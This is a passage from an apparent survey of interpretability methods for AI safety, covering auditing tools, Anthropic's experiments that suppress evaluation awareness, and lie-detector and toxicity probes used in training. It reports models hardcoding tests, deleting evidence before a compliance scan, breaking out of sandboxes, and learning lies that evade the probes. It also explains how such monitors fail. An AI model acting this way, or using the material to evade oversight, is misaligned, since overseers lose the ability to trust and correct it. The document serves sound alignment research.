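| Conversations | Milder | Roughly none, about 34% either way |
| Documents | Stricter | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | Down 3.8 points |

Each group contains 14 models, so the changes nearly cancel over the whole benchmark. Honesty steering pulled the average down a long way, cutting overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued those. The other four tools average roughly three points above chat alone. The small overall change may be why people cite the paper as finding no gain from white-box tools, which overstates the result. Success also varied a great deal between behaviours, so the losses of three or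 four points on the harder models are weak evidence that the tools do harm.

Some tools greatly improved the auditor's results on individual models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. The team had also used this model, along with 11 others, while developing its tools, so the results may overstate how well all the tools work. No white-box tool helped on the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The auditor found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when it could have the model write users' messages, because the invented users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic.

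The comparison may also have disadvantaged the white-box tools. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens used activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools generated new prompts and could use hints from the auditor. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of specific laws, the activations may contain little evidence of it when the model answers a generic question. Reading activations on the more varied prompts would test more fairly what the activations add.

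The auditor often failed to benefit from a reading even when it was informative. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and expect that it may narrow as agents improve. The gap also affected black-box tools. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could use plain text completion, it never did.

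*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion about activation oracles, citing work by Karvonen and colleagues in which the oracles gave auditing agents no clear gain. Neither result settles how well the tools would work on a problem that arose on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small part of a model that is fairly easy to interpret. Behaviour that develops over a long training run might be more spread out and harder to find.

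### Looking for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic first included this kind of interpretability in a release audit in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025) examines evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. On one set of 100 honeypots (invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave), Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

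To find what had changed during training, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of one snapshot of the model and checked that it also reconstructed the activations of other snapshots well. They then compared an early snapshot, taken after pretraining, with the final model and ranked the features by how much their activity had grown on each set of prompts.

On the honeypots, the feature that had grown most was one the team labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose on several tests of misbehaviour. Features changed very little on ordinary pretraining documents. The team measured features only on the honeypot prompts, so the result couldn't come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. The ranking still needed human judgement, because the top-ten lists also included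 features for colons in data files and for fragments of words.

A second method compared the models' outputs. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, then at α = 1 the difference of 1 is added to the new score, making it 4. When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4, the text mentioned tests more often and earlier. It sometimes mentioned them in scenarios where the normal Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggested that Sonnet 4.5 could detect a test without mentioning it.

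### Suppressing the test representations

To test whether these representations affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers steered against them. They used ten autoencoder features and four directions from contrasting prompts. They computed one direction, for example, by subtracting the activations for a sentence about an AI in an ordinary conversation from those for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing. They then pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every token.

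Suppressing any one of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, misbehaviour on the honeypots stayed at zero or rose from zero to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength. Mentions of tests fell by less, and the model never misbehaved, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

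In one honeypot, the model is an assistant at a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. With the direction for testing suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. The steering may have removed an unspoken suspicion that this was a test, or it may have impaired the model's reasoning.

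The effect was smaller in other tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on prompts about financial crimes. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing some directions made the model more likely to comply with harmful instructions, though it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Without any steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts. Sonnet 4.5 with its test awareness suppressed therefore did at least as well as Sonnet 4 did normally. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training had improved the model's behaviour in other ways too. thezvi also concluded in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test awareness wasn't the main cause of the improvement.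 The model had improved even where it could not have told a test from real use.

The experiment has two weaknesses that the random features don't address. First, a direction could combine test awareness with something like ethical caution, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic doesn't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct. Second, steering can produce states that never occur in normal use. To check this, Anthropic tested whether the features predicted which of 1,000 unsteered honeypot responses from an early snapshot were bad. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted bad ones weakly, but better than chance. Test awareness therefore seems to play some part in normal behaviour, though these features explain little of that behaviour.

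### How the audits developed in 2026

Anthropic continued this work on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing test awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts (the developer instructions that come before a conversation). This could mean that Opus 4.6 is easier to misuse in the real world than in tests. Alternatively, Anthropic suggested that checking for a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi thought it shouldn't be hard to find out which was true. He also noted that steering made the model mention tests less but often had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, these experiments may underestimate how much that awareness matters.

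Anthropic has also learned things about misbehaviour from the audits that text alone might not have shown. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that the model's internals indicated awareness that these actions were out of bounds. This affects how to fix the behaviour, because teaching a model the rules won't help much if it already represents them and acts anyway. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely separate tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

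The newest audit covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator with interpretability tools now reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

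*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on this measure, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Unlike the results in AuditBench, these scores can't be checked against a known answer.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, in either direction or size. A score of 6 could mean that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or that it declined to take part in a scenario it thought was fake. The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had put a number on the effect, even if a rough one.

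Such an estimate would help in judging the model's other results. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, which gave the model good reason to suspect a test. The improvement may be real, but these numbers don't show how much of it would persist outside a test. Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

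### Weight in release decisions

The Sonnet 4.5 findings had no stated role in Anthropic's formal release decision. In the section of the card that explains the decision, Anthropic didn't mention interpretability and based its choice of safeguards on capability tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3, its set of protections for models that might give serious help with dangerous weapons. Elsewhere in the card, it recommended making audits of this kind a standard part of testing before release.

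By 2026 Anthropic was also rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Its safety assessment drew on interpretability as well as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external tests. Anthropic still seems to give more weight to behavioural evidence. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the automated behavioural audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test.

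The clearest recent change in the risk rating came from events outside the audits. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty from incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Published cards don't show a case in which an interpretability finding alone stopped a release, though a company would have little reason to publish a card for a model it had decided not to release.

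### What analysis alone leaves undone

An audit doesn't change the model. Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 only in experiments, and users received the model with that awareness intact. The experiments gave Anthropic a reason to distrust some of its own tests. It concluded that it needed more realistic scenarios, and planned to repeat the experiment as it improved them, using the internal readings to check whether the new tests were more convincing.

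A clean audit is also weak evidence that a model has nothing to hide. On AuditBench's hardest group (models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training not to confess) the auditor succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average across tools. Suppose half of a developer's models had a behaviour as well hidden as that, and suppose, generously, that the auditor never raised a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that a model had a hidden behaviour would be

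(0.5 × 0.778) / (0.5 × 0.778 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

The audit would have reduced it by only six percentage points. On the easiest group, the best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs, and the same calculation gives about 12%. A developer auditing a real model doesn't know which figure applies. The small test sets add to the uncertainty. Seeing no misbehaviour in 100 honeypots is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, even if the scenarios represent real use perfectly.

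Another problem is that the audit comes after the developer has paid for the training. Anthropic compared snapshots and found that test representations had grown during training, but it did this after the final model was finished. Developers could take the same measurements at every snapshot during training and find problems sooner, though adjusting training after each bad result would bring back the leak that Amodei and MacDermott warned about.

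The audit does not reduce the released model's capability, because only a copy is steered. This matters because the steering in these experiments was rough. Anthropic's researchers set its strength by trial and error, found that steering too strongly made the model incoherent, and discarded the garbled transcripts. They could do this because no user depended on the steered copy. A developer who wanted the same change in a product would have to achieve it without making the model incoherent.

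The audit also did not reward Sonnet 4.5 for suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature, so the feature was as informative after the audit as before it. Ordinary training can still make a tool less accurate, as it did with the deception probes in Taufeeque and colleagues' coding experiments, so Anthropic had to check that its autoencoder worked across snapshots. Outside researchers can run similar experiments on models with public weights. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, combines a linear probe for test awareness with steering on six such models. Claude's weights are private, so the public mostly has to rely on the experiments Anthropic chooses to run and report.

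## Probes used to choose which answers a model learns from

An audit doesn't change the model, but a developer can use a probe to improve the model by helping to label answers for preference learning. Bad answers that the probe misses may then become examples for the model to follow. Two experiments tested this approach in 2025, one with lies and one with toxic language, and a much larger study repeated the experiment on lies in 2026.

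### A lie detector that decides which answers get reviewed

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) imagined a developer with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. Expensive labellers notice lies and prefer the truth, but the developer can't afford to have them check every answer. The developer therefore runs a probe on every answer and sends only the flagged ones to an expensive labeller.

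To test this, they built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer written by other language models. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault, while the deceptive one denies any incident and adds that usage is up 12%. Every deceptive answer contradicts facts stated in the model's instructions.

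Cundy and Gleave fitted the linear probe on 5% of the dataset, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the answer. It reached an AUC of 0.993 on the rest of the dataset, compared with 0.903 for a detector that used sparse autoencoder features.

They simulated the labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie the probe catches. The chance that the lie wins a comparison with the truth is

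P(lie wins) = e^(reward for the lie) / (e^(reward for the lie) + e^(reward for the truth))

For an undetected lie this is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. For a detected lie it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or about 12%. Cundy and Gleave report 5% for the detected lie, the formula's result for a reward gap of three points instead of two. The 2026 follow-up, which uses the same rewards, gives 12%.

If the probe catches a share t of the lies, lies win 73% × (1 − t) + 12% × t of all comparisons. This is 15% when the probe catches 95% of lies and 38% when it catches 57%. The labels favour the truth overall in both cases, but a model still scores highest by telling only lies that the probe misses, since each scores 2 and the truth scores 1.

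Developers might accept this risk to save money. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a cheap probe catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers. By Cundy and Gleave's method of counting, the developer needs about 18,000 expensive reviews, including those that provide the probe's training examples. The same number of reviews spread at random would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 0.15 × (−1) + 0.85 × 2 = 1.55, more than for the truth. With the probe, the average reward for a lie is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4.

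### Exploration and evasion

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only the fixed pairs in the dataset. Its loss for each pair is

−log sigmoid(β × (G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, G₂ is the same for the other answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point. The model never tries out an answer of its own.

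In the other method, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. If one of the eight is a kind of lie the probe misses, the model gets direct feedback that this kind of lie earns a high score.

The two methods gave very different results. With reinforcement learning, deception rates rose above 85% once the probe's true-positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%. Above 90%, the models were mostly honest. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the probe got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic true-positive rates. Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models in more detail, using 100 questions each:

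| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Comparisons that lies won (calculated) | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Before any of this training, Llama gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions, often when its instructions described an AI that outsiders were forcing to lie. Rates of 8% and 15% are therefore improvements, but a rate just under 25% would not be.

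The second row shows what critics of training on internals predicted. Lies lost most of the comparisons, but the model learned to tell the particular lies that won, so it lied almost every time. The DPO model stayed much closer to the average preference in its data. Cundy and Gleave suggest this is because DPO had only one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to learn which features of a lie keep the probe from detecting it.

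The probe ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model evaded it only through the wording of its answers. Many of the undetected lies still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught many of them by lowering the detection threshold, though this would also have produced more false alarms.

### Regularisation and the reward model

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

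return = reward − β × KL

KL divergence measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the reference model's. The reference model was Llama after one pass through the data, trained to imitate the preferred answers. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, the outcome depended on β. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest β every answer followed the same template. Deception fell towards zero as β increased. When the probe caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

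This protection depends on an honest reference model, since a strong penalty would keep the trained model close to a dishonest one just as well. A strong penalty may also limit what the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave doubted that frontier developers would accept strong regularisation, because recent training of reasoning models uses lower and lower values of β.

An accurate probe helps partly by leaving the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. In the training set of 58,500 pairs, a probe that catches 57% of lies leaves about 25,000 undetected, while one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900. This protection is weaker if the reward model needs fewer examples to learn. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, models lied in about 25% of answers with a probe that caught 88% of lies, and in about 90% with one that caught 70%. Larger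 models tend to need fewer examples, so a probe that is accurate enough today might not be for a later model.

### A test on larger models

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Gleave and Cundy, tested that worry in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They used Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and Qwen models up to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training so that every model ended up about equally far from its reference.

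Larger models told fewer undetected lies after training. When the probe caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers after training and 14% of the largest's. Larger reward models were better at recognising undetected lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but other effects outweighed this.

One of those effects, the trend with model size, has little to do with the probe. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they made things up, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. In a regression across training runs, the reference model's rate of undetected lies predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for such lies did. Much of the trend may therefore come from larger models being more honest to begin with. The result for the 405B model comes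 from a single run.

The follow-up suggests that the original study undercounted lies. Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge, but Hollinsworth and colleagues told it to count any answer that tries to create a false belief, including by omission. On one model trained with a 70% probe, GPT-4o found deception in 57.5% of answers under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. Where the two labels differed, a human who couldn't see either one agreed with the new label in 28 of 33 cases. The undercount was smaller for the untrained model, at 23.5% against 30%, so the old instructions understated the effect of training with a weak probe.

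The follow-up got better results than the original study with a cheaper version of the method, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 and sends none to expensive labellers. This punishes honest answers that the probe flags by mistake. In the original study, one model trained this way with a 95% probe lied noticeably more. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see that increase, even when the probe wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers, and they found about as many undetected lies as with the full method.

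### How accurate the probe is on real lies

A developer who wants to keep the true-positive rate above 90% has to know the rate on the lies that the model would tell during training. The figures above come from probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the probe on a different set of lies, it still caught enough lies to keep the trained models about as honest, but it also flagged many more honest answers. The false-positive rate passed 30% for Qwen models at a true-positive rate of 90%, and reached about 50% for the 8B Llama at a true-positive rate of 99%. With that Llama probe, about 55% of answers would go to expensive labellers even if only 10% were lies, which would remove much of the saving.

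The probe was worse at detecting lies that models told without being instructed to. Most of the deceptive answers the models wrote followed an instruction to deceive, but a small number did not. For instructed lies, the probe scored the lie above the truthful answer to the same question 90–100% of the time. For spontaneous lies, it did so only 53–72% of the time, where 50% is chance. At the threshold used in training, the probe flagged 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

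Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so the judge may have been too strict. But a developer would most want a probe to find subtle, spontaneous lies, since cheap labellers miss them too. If the probe's true detection rate for such lies is near 9%, training on its labels would reward most of them.

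Other recent probes also fall short of 90% on varied material. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested a probe that reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.82. If the false-positive rate on the test was also about 1%, the probe caught roughly 65% of the lies, which is within the range where Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement learning produced models that lie.

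When probes predict everyday preferences, disagreement among human annotators can limit their accuracy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used probes to label which answers people would prefer. The probes were about 75–80% accurate on one dataset but only 58–62% accurate on another, where human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time.

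### Ranking answers with a toxicity probe

Cundy and Gleave measured whether models became honest, while Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, focused more on whether probes still worked after training. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, in a version without safety training. The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier judged whether each reply was toxic.

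The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. A toxicity probe scored each reply from the model's activations, and the replies with the lowest and highest scores became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. A second version combined the votes of ten probes fitted on different data. A third used the text classifier instead of probes to rank the replies.

Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's toxicity score to the loss as a penalty while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. They wanted to let a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

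After each run they measured the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, held-out probes fitted on the original model but not used in training, and fresh probes fitted on the trained model. If only the training probes get worse, the model has probably evaded only those probes. If the held-out probes also get worse but fresh ones work, the information has probably moved to other directions. If fresh probes fail too, a linear probe may no longer be able to detect the property.

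| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier ranks | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe ranks | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes rank | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used here) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
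| Imitation, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The untrained model gave toxic replies 22–23% of the time. Ranking with probes reduced this to 14–15%, a slightly smaller reduction than ranking with the text classifier achieved. Wehner and Fritz hadn't expected probes to beat the classifier, because toxicity is visible in the text. Surprisingly, probes worked better on the models trained with probe rankings than on the model trained without any probe.

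They suggest that DPO tends to preserve the features the probe reads, because the model has to tell preferred from rejected replies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the DPO loss contains only the two texts and the choice between them, and a model trained on the classifier's choices also has to tell good replies from bad ones. Probe rankings might still favour distinctions that the model already represents along one direction, which would make training less likely to change that direction.

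### Why ordinary training can blunt a probe

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of a model. Further training changes those activations, and the direction the probe uses can shift unless the loss refers to it. The deception probes in Taufeeque and colleagues' coding experiments became much worse for this reason.

The AUC can also fall when nothing inside the model has changed. Suppose a probe separates blatantly toxic replies from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.99, and borderline toxic replies from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.75. If half of the toxic replies are blatant and half are borderline, the overall AUC is 0.87. Training that eliminates the blatant replies lowers it to 0.75, because only the borderline ones are left.

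In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, the text classifier that ranked replies in the third version also decided which replies counted as toxic in every version. The third version's model was therefore trained using the same classifier that evaluated it, so its 11% toxicity rate may be too low. The replies still flagged as toxic may also include more of the classifier's mistakes, which no probe for toxicity should be able to predict.

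The fresh probes' score of 0.770 also overstates what was lost. The held-out probes, which are also linear, reached 0.866 on the same model. If both scores come from comparable test replies, a linear probe can read toxicity from this model with an AUC of at least 0.866, and the fresh probes probably did worse because they were trained on too little data or poorer data. For truth probes, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly recommends scoring one fixed direction on every model and reporting it beside the refitted probes before concluding that a representation has changed. By that measure, the advantage of ranking with one probe shrinks from 0.926 against 0.770 with the fresh probes to 0.938 against 0.866 with the held-out probes.

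Fitting a new probe also protects less against evasion through wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted their lie detector on the trained models' activations and found the same rates of undetected lies as with the original detector. If a lie's wording resembles the truthful examples, a new probe fitted on the same examples can miss it too.

### The penalty in the loss

The probe penalty barely reduced toxicity. Imitating toxic comments raised the toxicity rate to 38%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 35%. A stronger penalty didn't clearly help. In a separate comparison using ten probes in turn, Wehner and Fritz found a rate of 40% with no penalty, and rates of 37%, 36%, 32% and 34% with penalty weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

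The set-up may explain much of this. The penalty applied to the model's activations on fixed toxic comments, so the model could lower it only by representing those comments differently, while the rest of the loss still trained it to predict them. Goodfire ran into the same conflict when it tried to delete pirate-speak from a model that still had to predict pirate-speak. The DPO runs had no such conflict, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking is better than a penalty when both are used on the same task.

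The training probes got slightly worse under the penalty, while fresh probes did as well as before. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the probe's scores on toxic and harmless text alike and left their order mostly unchanged. AUC depends only on the order, so it stays high. But a monitor with a fixed threshold would start missing toxic text until someone reset the threshold.

These toxicity results are preliminary. Each version ran with only one random seed, and the toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts. The difference between 38% and 35% is three replies, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven. Even the fall from 23% to 14% is only nine replies, though all three DPO runs moved in the same direction. Wehner and Fritz also couldn't tell whether ranking with probes had removed the toxic processing or had left it in place and only made the replies politer.

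They found little sign of damage to the model's general ability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was about 37 on Wikipedia articles after all three DPO runs and about 34 after all three imitation runs. The lie-detector studies don't show whether training harmed general ability, because Cundy and Gleave's dataset has no measure of how useful an answer is, and Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test other abilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues did notice some changes in style. After training, the smallest Qwen model began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", whether or not the answer was true.

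## A probe as the reward for reducing hallucinations

A developer can also use a probe's score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly available Google model with 12 billion parameters. They report a 58% reduction when probes also interrupt the trained model and have it correct itself. Without the interruptions, the trained model makes about 10% fewer false claims than before. They also report little change on standard benchmarks, and that the probes still worked on the trained model.

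### From a false claim to a reward

The questions came from the Longfact++ dataset and called for long, factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. About 20,000 questions were used for training and 999 for testing. They were designed to elicit specific details, which gives a model many chances to make something up.

In one answer, the model cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. No such book exists. The system handles a claim like this in four steps:

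1. A first probe finds the tokens that make up a checkable claim, in this case the citation.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a reply. Here it replied that there was no such book and that Valiant had published this work in research papers.
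4. A third probe grades the reply if it is a correction, and a fourth if it is a retraction. The grade becomes the main part of the reward.

All four probes are small networks that can weigh some tokens more heavily than others, so they are more flexible than a linear probe. To train them, Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma answer each training question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable Google model, picked out about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice by web search. It found 23% of them unsupported. The same Gemma model then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded its attempts. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

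Retractions are easier, so a model rewarded equally for both might only ever retract. The reward therefore favours corrections. If p is the probe's estimate that the reply succeeded, then

reward for a correction = p, kept between 0.1 and 0.95

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ, kept between 0.1 and 0.95)

After each round of training, λ changes by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4). If 60% of the replies are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 and the reward for retracting falls slightly. The untrained Gemma also judges each reply's text. An unreadable reply gets a reward of −0.2, and a vague one gets no reward.

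The model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Over 360 steps, this produces nearly 12 million replies, or about 2 billion tokens. The reward never scores the original claims, so the 10% reduction in false claims is a side effect of training the model to correct flagged claims.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

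During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processes the text that the trained model has written. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a follow-up from Goodfire, write out how this affects the gradient. For a reward R, it has two parts:

gradient of the average reward = average of (R × ∇ log P) + average of ∇R

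P is the probability that the model writes a given text, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first part makes high-scoring texts more likely, and the second changes the score a given text receives. When the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, each text's score is fixed, so the second part is zero.

Freezing the probe alone doesn't achieve this, because gradients can still pass through it into the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes such a set-up, which can lead to detector evasion. Developers could instead run the probe on the model being trained and block the gradient. That also removes the second part, but the score for a given text can still drift as the model's weights change.

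The first part can still reward text that the frozen copy misjudges. Suppose a model has two possible replies to a flagged claim: a wrong correction, which the probe overrates at 0.8, and a sound retraction, which earns 0.5. If it writes the wrong correction with probability P, its average reward is 0.8P + 0.5(1 − P) = 0.5 + 0.3P. Training pushes P towards 1 even though no gradient passes through the probe, so the model ends up giving the wrong correction every time.

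A penalty for drifting from a reference model limits this, but Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the total drift could still grow. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath said that in longer runs the model became incoherent and the team stopped training. He said this happened before the probe's signal failed. But if incoherent replies were still earning good scores, the reward had already stopped measuring what the team wanted.

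### Where the 58% comes from

Gemini, again with web search, checked the answers to the 999 test questions. The system can place each correction in the answer as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the corrected text, or it can keep the corrections separate. The paper's full results, averaged over three random seeds, allow a comparison of the different set-ups:

| Set-up | False claims written per answer | Reduction after counting repairs |
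|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no corrections | 17.5 | (baseline) |
| Untrained model, corrections in the text | 13.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, no corrections | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate | 15.8 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 9.7 | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 corrections in the text | 9.6 | 58% |

The last column gives the number of false claims per answer, minus those the model corrected or retracted, plus the true claims it wrongly changed. In the best set-up, the model writes 9.6 false claims per answer, corrects or retracts 3.1 of them, and wrongly changes 0.9 true ones. That leaves 7.4, which is 58% below 17.5.

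About 10 of the 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the text, and about 12.5 from the repairs. Corrections in the text help because later sentences no longer build on the error, and perhaps because they make the model more careful in general. The answers also contain about 7% fewer claims.

Much of this effect doesn't require training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter post about the paper, reports that corrections in the text reduce the untrained model's false claims by about 25%. Including the untrained model's repairs brings the reduction to 31%, and training raises it to 57% when the model writes one correction per claim. Without corrections in the text, the trained system also achieves a 31% reduction, but 21 of those percentage points come from repairs that readers would see only if the developer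 displayed them beside the answer.

Training on the probe's score worked better than two alternatives. In the first, the team trained Gemma to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions. In a test with one seed, this reduced hallucinations by 39% with corrections in the text, but the model by itself made as many false claims as before. In the second, an earlier version of the project, the reward was Gemma's own written judgement of its replies, and the model hallucinated more after training.

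The probes are also much cheaper to run than a fact-checker. The post puts the cost of training at roughly $2,500, but the paper gives $3,818 for computing the rewards alone over the first 300 steps. It estimates that web searches by Gemini would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the labels used to train the probes, for which Gemini made roughly 1.7 million requests to check claims and grade replies. At the paper's price of $35 per thousand, those requests would cost about $58,000. With that included, the web searches would cost between five and six times as much as the probes on a single run, though later runs could reuse the probes.

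### Effects on other abilities

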